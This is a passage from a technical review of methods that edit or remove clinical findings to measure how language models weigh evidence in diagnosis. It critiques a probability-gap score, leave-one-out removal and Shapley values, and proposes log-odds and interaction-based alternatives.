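where *shift* is the difference in meaning between the names of the two diagnoses and the w's are fixed weights. Each specialist sees the three highest-scoring edits. Its instructions class a gap above 0.2 as critical evidence, a gap of 0.1 to 0.2 as supporting evidence, and anything smaller as not discriminating. They also tell the specialist to prefer a diagnosis with large gaps to one with a higher probability.

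Ranking by gap size also selects gaps that are large by chance. Suppose ten edits have no real effect, but random variation gives each measured difference a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. The largest of the ten gaps will typically be about 11 points, which is enough to count as supporting evidence.

Editing a whole group of findings helps when they carry the same information, because removing them all shows what they contribute together. But the resulting gap doesn't show how much each finding contributes, so a weak finding may look important because the specialist grouped it with a strong one.

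### Two diagnoses in one subtraction

The formula for the gap is

gap = |P(d | C) − P(d′ | C′)|

C is the full case and C′ is the edited case. The diagnosis under test is d, and d′ is the diagnosis the model gives for the edited case. If d and d′ are the same, the gap is the absolute value of the probability drop, but if they differ, it doesn't measure a change in confidence in either diagnosis. The table compares the gap with the measures from the previous section in four invented tests of appendicitis.

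| Full case | Edited case | Gap | Probability drop for appendicitis | Log-odds change for appendicitis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis 80% | Gastroenteritis 80%, appendicitis 10% | 0 | 70 points | 3.58 |
| Appendicitis 80% | Appendicitis 60% | 0.20 | 20 points | 0.98 |
| Appendicitis 60% | Appendicitis 80% | 0.20 | −20 points | −0.98 |
| Appendicitis 2% | Gastroenteritis 42%, appendicitis 2% | 0.40 | 0 points | 0 |

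An edit that moves the model from 80% appendicitis to 80% gastroenteritis has a gap of zero, although it has changed the diagnosis. The ranking formula partly compensates, because a change of diagnosis increases the shift term, so the edit may still reach the specialists. They would then see a new diagnosis alongside a gap that their instructions class as not discriminating. The last row shows the opposite error, where an edit leaves the probability of appendicitis unchanged but produces a gap of 0.40.

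Because the gap is an absolute value, it also doesn't show whether the original findings supported the diagnosis or counted against it. A fall in the probability of appendicitis from 80% to 60% suggests that they supported it, and a rise from 60% to 80% suggests that they counted against it, but the gap is the same.

The units are also unclear. The method section describes both terms as log probabilities, but the published values look like ordinary probabilities, since they lie between 0 and 1 and include zeros. This matters for the cut-offs, because if the gap were a difference in log probabilities, even a fall from 5% to 4% would exceed 0.2 and count as critical.

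Even with ordinary probabilities and a single diagnosis, how the cut-offs classify a finding depends on the starting probability. A finding with a likelihood ratio of 2.5 can count as critical when the probability is near 50%, while one with a ratio of 11 counts as not discriminating if removing it lowers the probability from 99% to 90%.

### A patient with fluid in the lungs

The team illustrates the system with a 50-year-old man who had surgery for a brain haemorrhage. Eight days later, after doctors had declared him brain-dead, he was transferred to intensive care for organ donation. He had pink frothy secretions in his airway, crackles in both lungs and cloudy patches on both sides of his chest X-ray. The correct diagnosis was neurogenic pulmonary oedema, fluid in the lungs caused by a brain injury. The model's other candidates were acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe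 inflammation of the lungs, and transfusion-related acute lung injury (TRALI), a reaction to donated blood. The case description doesn't mention a transfusion.

One specialist tested TRALI by changing the secretions, the crackles and the X-ray finding together. The model had given TRALI a probability of 0.000 on the full case. On the edited case it diagnosed ARDS with probability 0.404, and the specialist concluded that the three findings were "an important evidence group". But a probability that rounds to 0.000 is below 0.0005, so the edit can't have lowered the probability of TRALI by more than that. The whole gap comes from the probability of ARDS, which may have been just as high before the edit.

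In another test from the same discussion, the model's diagnosis changed from neurogenic oedema to rejection of a heart transplant, with a probability of 0.000. The gap therefore equals the probability of neurogenic oedema on the full case. It would be the same whether the edit had ruled out neurogenic oedema or hardly affected its likelihood.

The probabilities are also hard to interpret. In the final round, one specialist chose neurogenic oedema with a probability of 0.996 and another chose ARDS with a probability of 0.986, although both were the same model discussing the same patient. The system takes these figures from the tokens of the diagnosis each agent writes, so they probably depend heavily on the argument the agent has just written. An agent that has just argued for ARDS is unlikely to then name another disease. Since the baseline probability in the gap comes from the previous round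 of discussion, a gap could partly reflect a change in the model's argument rather than in the evidence.

The final answer was still correct. The lung specialist switched from ARDS after others pointed to the brain haemorrhage, which explained why the man's lungs had filled with fluid. One specialist also noticed that frothy secretions, which had a high gap score, occur in both ARDS and neurogenic oedema and so can't distinguish between them.

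### Did the edits lower the model's confidence?

The team tested the system on three sets of cases: hospital records of four common abdominal conditions (MIMIC), published case reports (MedCaseReasoning) and emergency-department notes (ER-Reason). To check whether the specialists picked out findings that mattered, the team measured how often editing a finding lowered the model's probability for its diagnosis. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, the probability fell 78.8% of the time on MIMIC, 85.3% on MedCaseReasoning and 89.5% on ER-Reason.

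These shares include only edits that left the model's diagnosis unchanged. This avoids comparing confidence in two different diseases and keeps the sign of the change. But it also excludes the edits that changed the diagnosis, which probably include those with the strongest effects.

For DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, the shares were 77.7%, 50.4% and 57.8%. The team describes the results for both models as strong evidence that the specialists extract the right findings, but 50.4% is close to what random changes in confidence would produce. When token probabilities were unavailable for DeepSeek, the team used percentages from the model's written output. These are often round numbers, so some edits may have produced no measurable change, which would lower the share of falls. The team doesn't report how many changes were zero.

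A fall in confidence after a finding is edited is weak evidence about that finding unless edits to irrelevant parts of the case leave confidence unchanged. The baseline diagnosis is usually one the model has just favoured, and its confidence may be unusually high because of the reasoning it happened to write. A second measurement will then tend to be lower even if the edit has no effect. To account for this, the team would have needed to compare the fall with those produced by editing randomly chosen findings or changing only the wording, but it reported no such comparison.

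The results for the six edits suggest that the choice of edit matters. On MedCaseReasoning, negation had the largest median drop, 41 points, as might be expected because it replaces supporting evidence with contrary evidence. Intensifying a finding had the smallest, though still 26 points. On ER-Reason, the median drop was 37 points for replacement, 29 for intensifying and 21 for insertion.

The specialists were supposed to edit findings that supported the diagnosis, so making one more severe should often have raised the model's confidence. There are exceptions, since a slight fever fits appendicitis better than a very high one. Still, confidence typically dropped by more than 25 points, which suggests that some of the measured effect comes from editing the case and asking again, regardless of what the edit is.

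The drops on MIMIC were smaller, with the largest median drop, 16 points, coming from inserting a finding. The team attributes the smaller drops to the model being strongly anchored to the original description of these easier cases. The shape of the probability scale could also produce smaller drops if the model started close to certainty.

Other researchers have tested edits that should make no difference. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) examines how models' advice to patients changes when someone rewrites the case in a different tone or changes the patient's gender. It compares only cases for which most clinicians gave the same advice before and after the rewrite. Even so, GPT-4o's accuracy on one type of recommendation fell from 96.0% to 86.6% when the writer sounded uncertain. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) also measures how often a model's final diagnosis changes when researchers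 reorder, repeat or paraphrase the evidence, or add irrelevant text. Adding edits like these to You's system would show how large a gap can be when the medical evidence hasn't changed.

### Better diagnoses without a valid measure

The system had the highest average accuracy on each of the seven models the team tested. The table compares it with simply asking the model to think step by step, and with the most accurate of the eight alternatives for each model. Some of the alternatives also used several agents.

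| Model | Step-by-step request | Best alternative | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.8% | 35.4% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.6% | 38.7% | 40.2% |
| m1-7b-23k | 34.6% | 35.2% | 36.8% |
| MedReason-8B | 24.4% | 29.3% | 31.5% |
| medgemma-1.5-4b | 34.5% | 36.5% | 40.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.7% | 51.1% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.5% | 58.1% | 62.1% |

The lead over the best alternative was between 1.5 and 4.4 points, and it wasn't statistically significant for any of the seven models. The test sets were small, with about 50 cases for the two largest models and 80 to 100 for each of the others. Coming first with every model is still encouraging, although the models were diagnosing many of the same patients.

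The team tested how much each part of the system contributed by removing the parts one at a time and running Llama on 30 cases from MedCaseReasoning. Removing case editing caused the largest fall in accuracy, from 43.3% to 23.3%, a difference of six diagnoses. The full system had scored 22.7% on the team's set of 100 MedCaseReasoning cases, so the 30 cases were unusually favourable to it. The team also reports that its chosen settings outperformed the alternatives it tested. If it chose them using the same 30 cases, that could explain part of the advantage.

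Even a large, reliable fall in accuracy after removing case editing wouldn't show that the gap measures evidence correctly, because this removes the edited cases, the diagnoses they produced and the extra time spent considering alternatives, along with the scores. A better test would keep the edited cases but shuffle their scores. If accuracy stayed the same, the specialists would be benefiting from editing the cases rather than from the scores.

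*Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning*, which builds on this work, separates two effects of making a model reconsider:

gain in accuracy = share of cases corrected − share of cases spoiled

A case is corrected if the model changes a wrong answer to a right one, and spoiled if it does the reverse. In one experiment, training the model on more examples improved its diagnoses. It still corrected 36 cases, but it no longer spoiled any.

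The same work includes a patient with severe acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The model initially put the probability of death at 0.85, then lowered it to 0.14 after considering whether the acidosis might have a reversible cause. The patient survived, so the second prediction was better. The drop of 71 percentage points came from reconsidering the same findings, so it doesn't measure the weight of any one of them.

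You's team also had two physicians compare 12 pairs of written explanations, one from the system and one from a request to reason step by step. Both physicians co-wrote the paper, but they didn't know which method had produced which explanation. They trusted the system's explanation more in 66.7% of their judgements and the alternative in 16.7%. They gave the same answer about trust for only half of the pairs. Neither physician rated the gap scores or judged whether the findings with large gaps were the important ones, so their preferences are evidence only about the explanations.

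The team acknowledges that it used few cases and few raters, that the gap requires token probabilities which many commercial models don't provide, and that the system handles only text. It also says the system can't guarantee correct reasoning without outside medical knowledge. None of these limits concerns the comparison of two different diagnoses, a problem that would remain in a larger study.

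### Other ways to test a model by editing the case

Following a single outcome makes the results much easier to interpret. Zurdo Tagliabue, Boll and colleagues (2025) did this in *DeVisE* with 1,001 notes on intensive-care patients. They changed one item at a time, such as the heart rate or the patient's age, and recorded how the predicted risk of death and length of stay changed. For vital signs, they also checked the direction of the change. Raising the heart rate from 89 to 120 beats per minute, for example, should raise the predicted risk of death. If the predicted risk falls instead, the model has made an error that an absolute difference would not show.

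Across eight models, the predicted risk of death moved in the expected direction 67% of the time when the models read full notes, and 88% of the time when the notes contained only demographic details and vital signs. The researchers suggest that the other information in a full note dilutes the influence of the vital signs. This dilution may be partly reasonable, since a fast heart rate can add little if the rest of the note already shows how ill the patient is.

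Their results also show that a more accurate model can respond less sensibly to edits. On full notes, GPT-OSS-120B predicted death or survival correctly 88% of the time, but its risk estimates moved in the expected direction for only 65% of the edits. Phi4-14B was right about just 28% of patients, yet 73% of its changes were in the expected direction. Only 7% of the patients died, so a model can achieve high accuracy by predicting survival for nearly everyone.

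The expected directions come from clinical severity scales, not from comparisons of similar patients. On the scale for systolic blood pressure, 90 to 119 is normal and 120 to 139 is high, so an increase from 110 to 130 counts as a deterioration. But that increase may not make an intensive-care patient more likely to die, so a model that left its risk estimate unchanged might be right.

In *LLM Sensitivity Evaluation Framework for Clinical Diagnosis*, Yan, Fu and colleagues (2025) took 4,603 diagnostic questions from medical examinations, changed or removed the patient's age, gender, symptoms or test results, and asked physicians to work out how each edit affected the correct answer. Removing one symptom changed the correct answer to 31% of the questions, while reversing whether a symptom was present changed it for 84%. Removing a finding and negating it therefore had very different effects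 on physicians' answers, as they do in theory.

GPT-4 answered 79% of the original questions correctly, but only 345 (5%) of the 6,528 edited questions whose correct answer had changed. Part of the difficulty was that the new answer was sometimes an option that models may be reluctant to choose, such as "None of the above" or a statement that the question was inconsistent. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. Yan and colleagues also recorded answers, not probabilities, so a model whose confidence fell from 95% to 55% would appear not to have responded to the edit.

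Researchers can also remove a finding without editing the text. Jordan and Shetty (2025), in *Quantifying Symptom Causality in Clinical Decision Making*, trained a small language model to discard information about chest pain from its internal representation of a case. They compared its disease probabilities with those of an ordinary version. The average probability of bronchitis was 27 points higher in the ordinary version, while the probability of bronchiolitis was almost the same in both. This method measures each disease separately and shows whether the finding raises or lowers its probability, but the two models were trained differently, so some of the difference may be unrelated to chest pain. The altered model may also have retained the information, because its error at detecting chest pain fell slightly during training, when successful forgetting should have made it rise.

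### Repairing the score

A small change to the formula gives a better score. The researcher chooses a diagnosis d before editing the case, then reports the signed change in the log-odds of d, regardless of which disease the model ranks first after the edit. A positive score means the edit made d less likely, and a negative score means it made d more likely.

You's system could calculate this score with little extra work because it already fixes three candidate diagnoses. The researcher could give the model the same list for both versions of the case, with "another diagnosis" as a fourth option, and record the probability of each option letter. The researcher should do this before the agents begin their discussion, so that an argument written in one version doesn't affect the comparison. Publishing both probabilities alongside the score would also help readers identify cases like TRALI, which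 had a starting probability below 0.0005 (log-odds below −7.6). The report should then say that the model had effectively ruled out the disease before the edit.

The researcher should publish a separate score for each of the six edits, including scores too small to interest the specialists. The researcher also needs a comparison set of edits that reword the case without changing its findings. If removing a finding changes the log-odds by 1.2 and rewording the case changes them by 0.5 in the same direction on average, only about 0.7 can reasonably be credited to the finding.

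A doctor choosing between two particular diseases needs a slightly different calculation. The repaired score compares d with everything else the patient might have. To see whether a finding favours d over a rival r, the researcher can follow the ratio of their probabilities:

score against r = ln[P(d | C)/P(r | C)] − ln[P(d | C′)/P(r | C′)]

Suppose a model gives the man with fluid in his lungs a 60% probability of neurogenic oedema and a 20% probability of ARDS. When the frothy secretions are removed from the case description, it gives 30% and 10%. The repaired score for neurogenic oedema is 1.25, so the secretions support it. But the score for neurogenic oedema against ARDS is zero, because neurogenic oedema is three times as likely as ARDS both before and after the edit. The secretions are good evidence that the man has fluid in his lungs, but they don't help decide which of the two conditions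 caused it.

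## Removing one symptom at a time: the psoriasis and malaria narratives

A simpler method is to remove each finding once and follow the same diagnosis throughout. Ahmed (2026), in *Is a 9B Decision Foundation Model Needed for Symptom-to-Disease Classification?*, did this with four short descriptions of illness. One clause about silvery scales accounted for nearly all of the model's confidence in psoriasis, whereas no single clause seemed to matter for malaria. The malaria result is misleading, partly because the model's confidence started so close to 100% and partly because the clauses in the malaria description can substitute for one another.

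### Four short narratives

Ahmed used Clef-Flash, a model with 9 billion parameters from the internet company Cloudflare. It divides a total probability of 100% among a fixed list of options, rather than writing text as a chatbot does. Ahmed trained it on 960 descriptions from Symptom2Disease, a public dataset covering 24 diseases, and it then identified the right disease for 95.4% of another 240 descriptions. Two much simpler classifiers, which count words and word pairs, scored 98.75%, so a few distinctive words are probably enough to identify most of these diseases.

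Ahmed reports the probability drop and a second measure, the relative drop. If P is the model's probability for the disease on the full text and P′ is its probability after the removal of one clause, then

relative drop = (P − P′) / P

If a different disease ranks first after the removal, Ahmed also records the change of diagnosis and the new disease's probability. The probability drop and the relative drop are nearly equal when P is close to 100%, as it was in all four narratives. They differ greatly for an unlikely disease. For example, a fall from 2% to 1% is a probability drop of one percentage point and a relative drop of 50%.

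The table gives some of the results. The last column, calculated from the published probabilities, is the log-odds change.

| Narrative | Clause removed | Before | After | Drop (points) | Log-odds change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psoriasis | Dry silvery scales | above 99.99% | 0.12% | 99.88 | above 15.9 |
| Arthritis | Painful joint swelling | 98.69% | 8.18% | 90.52 | 6.74 |
| Arthritis | Stiff neck | 98.69% | 98.02% | 0.67 | 0.42 |
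| Arthritis | Difficulty walking | 98.69% | 99.25% | −0.55 | −0.56 |
| Malaria | Shaking chills | 99.98% | 99.96% | 0.02 | about 0.7 |
| Malaria | High fevers | 99.98% | 99.97% | 0.01 | about 0.4 |
| Malaria | Return every two days | 99.98% | 99.99% | −0.01 | about −0.7 |

Removing any other clause from the psoriasis narrative changed the probability by less than 0.001 points. In the malaria narrative and a fourth narrative about asthma, no removal changed the probability by more than 0.02 points. Ahmed concludes that the model relied on a single distinguishing clause when the narrative had one, and that the probability stayed stable when other clauses still supported the diagnosis.

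### A drop of 0.02 points

At a probability of 99.98%, the odds of malaria are about 5,000 to 1. Removing the shaking chills halves them to about 2,500 to 1, though the drop in probability looks like zero. The published probabilities are rounded to two decimal places, so the odds could have fallen by any factor from 1.4 to 3. Ahmed reports that removing a symptom from the malaria narrative never changed the probability by more than 0.018 percentage points, which narrows the range to about 1.6 to 2.1.

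Removing the stiff neck from the arthritis narrative lowers the probability more than 30 times as much as removing the chills does, but the stiff neck multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Ranking symptoms by probability drop would therefore place the stiff neck far above the chills, even though the chills have a slightly higher weight of evidence.

Fever that returns every two days is a classic sign of malaria, and Ahmed labelled that clause a cardinal symptom. Yet removing it made the model more confident, roughly doubling the odds (allowing for rounding, the factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 4). This change is easier to notice in log-odds than in percentage points, where it is only 0.01.

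For asthma, even this rough calculation is impossible, because every probability rounds to 100.00%. If the model started at 99.9999%, removing a symptom could divide the odds by ten and still lower the probability by less than 0.001 percentage points. Ahmed suggests that a reliable model's confidence should fall by far less than one point when a secondary symptom is removed. In the asthma narrative, the drop is that small for "feeling exhausted", but also for "struggling to breathe", which is a main symptom.

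The psoriasis result has the opposite problem. The model's figures imply that the silvery scales multiply the odds of psoriasis by at least 8 million. To justify that, the scales would have to be at least 8 million times as common in psoriasis as in the other diseases that could cause the same rash, which no study of patients could establish. The model's training may explain some of the excess, because this kind of training rewards ever more extreme probabilities. Ahmed kept the version from the fourth of five rounds, when the model typically gave the correct disease a probability of about 97% on the training descriptions.

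Without the scales, the text describes an itchy red rash on cracked skin that bleeds occasionally. The model gave impetigo, a bacterial skin infection, a probability of 99.59%. Ahmed says a clinician would probably keep several possibilities open. The text doesn't mention the honey-coloured crusts that impetigo typically forms. Eczema is a common cause of such a rash, but it isn't among the 24 options. The model was less confident on the shortened arthritis narrative, giving 39% to cervical spondylosis (wear in the neck) and 37% to a drug reaction.

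Ahmed acknowledges writing and choosing all four narratives to illustrate the method. No clinician checked which clauses counted as hallmarks, and Ahmed didn't test whether the model's probabilities were calibrated. It's unclear whether the model's confidence depended on the scales as a sign of psoriasis or only on the word "silvery". Describing the same scales in other words would help to settle this.

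### When one finding can replace another

In 2008, long before today's language models, Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko proposed explaining a classifier's prediction for a single case by hiding one input at a time. They offered three ways to compare the results: subtracting the probabilities, subtracting their logarithms (a measure of information), or subtracting the log-odds, which gives the weight of evidence. The choice matters for the shaking chills in the malaria narrative, where subtracting either the probabilities or their natural logarithms gives 0.0002, but subtracting the log-odds gives about 0.7.

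*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) applies the log-probability version to language models under its usual name, *leave-one-out*. Leave-one-out requires one run of the model on the full text and one for each piece removed, so a record with 20 findings takes 21 runs.

All three versions fail when findings duplicate one another. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, illustrate this with the logical expression "1 OR 1", which equals 1 if at least one of its two values is 1. Hiding either value still leaves the result certain to be 1, so leave-one-out assigns no importance to either.

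A medical record can easily have the same structure. Suppose a laboratory report says that a patient's blood contains malaria parasites, and a referral letter repeats the result. The model gives malaria a probability of 10% if the record contains neither statement, and 90% if it contains either one or both. Removing only the report or only the letter leaves the probability unchanged, but removing both lowers it by 80 percentage points. Removing one statement at a time would therefore give the strongest evidence in the record a score of zero, in log-odds as well as in probability.

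Something similar probably happened in Ahmed's malaria narrative. If the model started with equal probabilities for all 24 diseases, the whole narrative raised the log-odds of malaria by about 11.7. If the findings were independent, their weights would add up to that total. But no single removal lowers the log-odds by more than about 0.7, and the four changes sum to roughly zero. Chills, fever and sweating describe the same attack of illness, so when two of them are already in the narrative, the third may add little to the model's confidence in malaria.

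The cause may also lie in the model's scores, before they are turned into probabilities. *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications* (2019) uses the term *saturation* for a model whose output stays the same after part of the supporting evidence is removed. The flat ends of the probability scale can produce saturation, but some of the paper's image classifiers remained saturated even without the final step that turns scores into probabilities. Log-odds therefore can't always fix this. In Clef-Flash, part of each disease's score is a cosine similarity, which measures how well two lists of numbers match and can't exceed 1. Once the match is nearly perfect, another symptom can add very little to that part of the score.

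Removing findings together as well as separately would expose the redundancy. Ahmed removed only one clause at a time, so the results can't show which malaria clauses can substitute for each other. To save time, Liu and colleagues first remove whole paragraphs, then examine only the most important ones. In their test on questions about sets of documents, a paragraph's score had a 0.97 correlation with the sum of its sentences' scores. In the malaria record, this method would also find the important paragraph if it contained both the report and the letter, but each sentence in that paragraph would score zero.

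### Sharing the credit

Štrumbelj and Kononenko solved this by examining every combination of known and hidden inputs. They divided the total change among the inputs using the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to share a team's winnings among its players. For each patient, the calculation starts with an empty record and adds the findings one at a time, crediting each with the resulting change in probability. A finding's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order.

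With two findings, f and g, there are only two orders:

Shapley value of f = ½ × [P(f alone) − P(neither)] + ½ × [P(both) − P(g alone)]

For the laboratory report this is ½ × (90 − 10) + ½ × (90 − 90), or 40 points. The letter also gets 40, and together they account for the full 80. In the "1 OR 1" example, someone who knew neither value would expect a 1 three quarters of the time, so the two values split the remaining quarter and get 1/8 each.

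For n findings, the formula adds up a finding's effect on every set S of the others, where s is the number of findings in S:

Shapley value of f = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [P(S and f) − P(S)]

The values always add up to the total change. Findings with identical effects get equal credit, and a finding that never changes anything gets none. Only the Shapley value satisfies these three conditions together with a rule for adding the results of separate games.

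Averaging over orders also helps when independent findings together bring the probability close to 100%. In the earlier example of three findings with a likelihood ratio of 10 each, removing any one lowered the probability by only 7 points, whereas each has a Shapley value of about 30 points. But the calculation doesn't distinguish these independent findings from duplicates like the laboratory report and the letter, because it divides the total among the findings in both cases.

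Each additional finding doubles the number of versions of the text required, so Ahmed's four clauses would need 16, while 20 findings would need 1,048,576. Štrumbelj and Kononenko reduced the work by sampling random orders of the findings. In the worst case, keeping 99% of the estimates within one percentage point of the truth takes about 65,000 samples per finding, though about 1,000 gave reasonably small errors in their tests. Each sample requires two predictions, so even 1,000 samples per finding would mean 40,000 runs of a language model for one patient with 20 findings.

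Many of those runs would use strange texts. One version of the malaria narrative would say only that something recurs every two days. Štrumbelj and Kononenko avoid blanks by filling hidden inputs with random values, each equally likely, but this can create patients who couldn't exist, such as a pregnant man.

Equal credit for duplicates is also a convention, and it makes each mention's score depend on how many times the finding is recorded. If a discharge summary repeated the laboratory result a third time, each mention would get 27 points instead of 40, although the patient and the model's diagnosis hadn't changed. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) demonstrates this with SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values. In one malware detector, adding an exact copy of each input roughly halved the original's credit without changing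 the detector's predictions. In a second detector, credit shifted erratically, with some groups of inputs losing more than 80% and others briefly gaining.

*Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) objects that Shapley values fail to detect redundancy. In its example, two identical models each get half the credit, though either could be dropped without loss. *MinShap* (2026) separates how much an input contributes to a prediction from whether it adds anything once all the others are available. A doctor deciding whether to order a second malaria test wants to know what it would add, so the leave-one-out score of zero is the right answer. But that score doesn't explain why the model is so confident. To find that out, it is better to treat the duplicates as one finding and remove them together.

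### One patient or a whole dataset

Researchers also remove findings from every case in a dataset to see whether a model performs worse. *ConfTriage* (Islam, Abdaljalil et al., 2026) asked language models to judge whether lung nodules, small growths visible on CT scans, were malignant. The models read written descriptions based on radiologists' ratings of features such as the nodule's margin and its *spiculation*, the spikes that can radiate from a cancer. Both features are closely associated with malignancy, so the study tested whether the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, depended on them.

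Its AUROC, here the chance that a malignant nodule scores higher than a benign one, was 0.907 with the full description, 0.912 without spiculation, 0.900 without the margin and 0.902 without either. These differences are well within the statistical uncertainty. The interval around the full-description figure is about twice as wide as the others, which suggests the team calculated it on fewer nodules than the 955 in the dataset.

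Spiculation may still have mattered for a particular nodule. Deleting it could lower the model's estimated probability of malignancy for a malignant nodule from 95% to 75% without affecting the AUROC, provided the nodule still scored higher than the same benign ones. The description also retained the nodule's diameter and whether its outline was lobed, which may have supplied much of the same information. The model did respond to the descriptions as a whole, since reversing the features' meanings lowered its AUROC from 0.909 to 0.820. The malignancy labels are also radiologists' ratings, not biopsy results, so the AUROC measures agreement with radiologists' judgement.

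Removing a whole category of information leaves a model with fewer substitutes than removing a single finding. *MedClarify* (2026) hid one category of patient information at a time, such as symptoms, laboratory results or imaging, from Llama-3.3-70B, and the model's diagnostic accuracy fell across three sets of cases. A model can therefore depend heavily on laboratory results as a whole even if removing any one of them would make little difference.

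### Text with pieces missing

A shortened description may be unlike anything in the model's training data. The model's answer could then change partly because the text is odd and partly because evidence is missing. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, measured this with eight language models. One task was to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither.

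After the researchers deleted every noun, Muse Glimmer 30B gave the same answer to between 96% and 99% of the questions on three test sets. On the original text, its most common answer had accounted for no more than 64%. Other models shifted less, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave one answer to 87% of the questions in one test set, up from 52%. Judged by its raw answers, it seemed to have kept only 22% of its above-chance performance on that set. When the researchers corrected for the bias by subtracting each answer's average score across all the shortened questions, the figure rose to 49%, which means that a general preference for one answer caused more than a third of the apparent loss.

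Impetigo could be a similar default for Clef-Flash when a description of a rash lacks detail. Ahmed's edits were much milder, though, removing only a single clause and leaving the grammar intact. The shortened psoriasis text still has about 16 words, which is within the range of the training descriptions but below their average of 31. A researcher could test whether impetigo is a default by shortening many descriptions of different rashes and counting how often it came first. If it nearly always did, its average log-odds on those texts would be a fairer baseline than zero for judging the 99.59%.

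Researchers have tried correcting the model's outputs and retraining the model. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) fits a correction to a model's outputs using inputs with randomly chosen parts missing, and tests it on medical images, patient data and medical examination questions. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) proposes training the model on texts cut to as little as 5% of their words, with the correct answers unchanged. This training made models much less sensitive to how unusual a text looks when words are missing.

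Retraining would suit diagnosis well in principle. A model trained on many psoriasis descriptions with the scales removed, and on similarly shortened descriptions of other rashes, would learn how often each disease occurs given the remaining words. Its answer to a shortened text would be closer to the probability of disease with the finding unknown, which is what removal is supposed to measure. But the researcher would be explaining the retrained model, which might reach a diagnosis differently from the model doctors use.

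## Testing combinations of findings: an audit of five medical models

An audit published in July 2026 tested findings in combination, whereas Ahmed removed one clause at a time. The auditors chose up to eight findings from each case, showed language models every possible combination of them, and looked for findings whose joint effect differed from the sum of their separate effects. Medical reviewers then judged whether a sample of the strongest effects made clinical sense. Most did, but the size of an effect was a poor predictor of whether the reviewers thought it made sense.

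### Every selection of eight findings

The main test used 500 simulated patients from *DDXPlus*, a public dataset of about 1.3 million such patients covering 49 diseases. Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues (2022) created each patient by drawing a disease first, then drawing symptoms and history according to how often these occur with that disease. The auditors also used two sets of 200 case reports, CupCase and MedCase, with six findings per case.

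Eight findings can be shown or hidden in 256 ways and six in 64 ways, so each model had to answer 153,600 questions. In the simulated cases, the auditors mixed findings typical of the correct diagnosis with findings typical of competing diagnoses, findings recorded as absent, and vague findings. The rest of the case stayed in the text whichever findings were hidden.

The five models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Four were trained for medicine (OpenBioLLM, MedGemma, BioMistral and Med42), and Qwen2.5 is a general model. The auditors gave each model the findings and a lettered list of diagnoses, then recorded the log probability the model assigned to each letter.

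### The margin over the closest rival

From these the auditors calculated a *margin* for the correct diagnosis:

margin = ln P(diagnosis) − ln P(closest rival)

If a model gives asthma 60% and its closest rival, bronchitis, 20%, the margin for asthma is ln(60/20), or about 1.10. The margin is positive when the diagnosis ranks first and negative when it doesn't.

A change in the margin tracks one diagnosis and shows whether the finding supported it, like the score against a chosen rival described earlier. The Counterfactual Probability Gap did neither. A change in the margin also avoids the flattening of probability drops near 100%. But the auditors didn't fix the rival in advance, and the closest one can change between versions of the case, so two margins for asthma may compare it with different diseases.

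A margin isn't a calibrated probability. If one model's margins were always exactly twice another's, the two would rank every list of diagnoses identically, but every effect measured in the first would be twice as large. The auditors counted an effect as strong if it changed the margin by at least 0.5, so an overconfident model would have more effects counted as strong even if it used the evidence the same way as another model.

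The order of the options can also affect the answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, shuffled the options in 4,183 medical examination questions, and a MedGemma model of the audited size changed its written answer 59.1% of the time. When they read the letter probabilities directly, as the auditors did, the share of answers under each letter differed from the share of correct answers by an average of 1.3 percentage points, compared with 13.7 for written answers. The model could still prefer A on some questions and D on others if those preferences balanced out overall. A constant preference for one letter cancels out when margins are subtracted, as long as the closest rival stays the same.

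### How two findings act together

Let v be the margin with only the named findings shown and the other selected findings hidden. The *interaction* of findings f and g is

interaction = v(f and g) − v(f) − v(g) + v(neither)

If the two findings simply add up, this is zero. The table works through two invented cases.

| Diagnosis and findings | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Interaction |
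|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria: laboratory report, referral letter | −2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | −4.4 |
| Asthma: no fever, normal heart scan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

In the malaria record from the previous section, the letter repeats the laboratory's result, and either document raises the probability from 10% to 90%. With a single rival, the margin equals the log-odds. Each document alone adds 4.4 to it, and the two together also add 4.4 rather than 8.8. The interaction is therefore −4.4, which corrects the double counting.

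In the second row, asthma, pneumonia and heart failure start out equally likely. The absence of fever makes pneumonia 20 times less likely relative to asthma but doesn't affect heart failure, so asthma is still tied with heart failure and the margin stays at zero. A normal heart scan makes heart failure less likely by the same factor but leaves asthma tied with pneumonia. Only the two findings together put asthma ahead of both, by a margin of ln 20, or about 3.0.

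For any set S of findings, the formula becomes

interaction of S = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T)

where the sum runs over every subset T of S, including the empty one, and the bars count findings. The auditors calculated it for single findings, pairs and triples. For a single finding, it is the change in the margin when that finding is added while the other selected findings are hidden.

Removing a finding from the full case lowers the margin by the sum of all the interactions that include it. For the laboratory report, this sum is 4.4 − 4.4 = 0, the misleading score from the previous section. The Shapley value instead splits each interaction equally among its findings, so the report and the letter get 2.2 each.

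### When a negative interaction is good medicine

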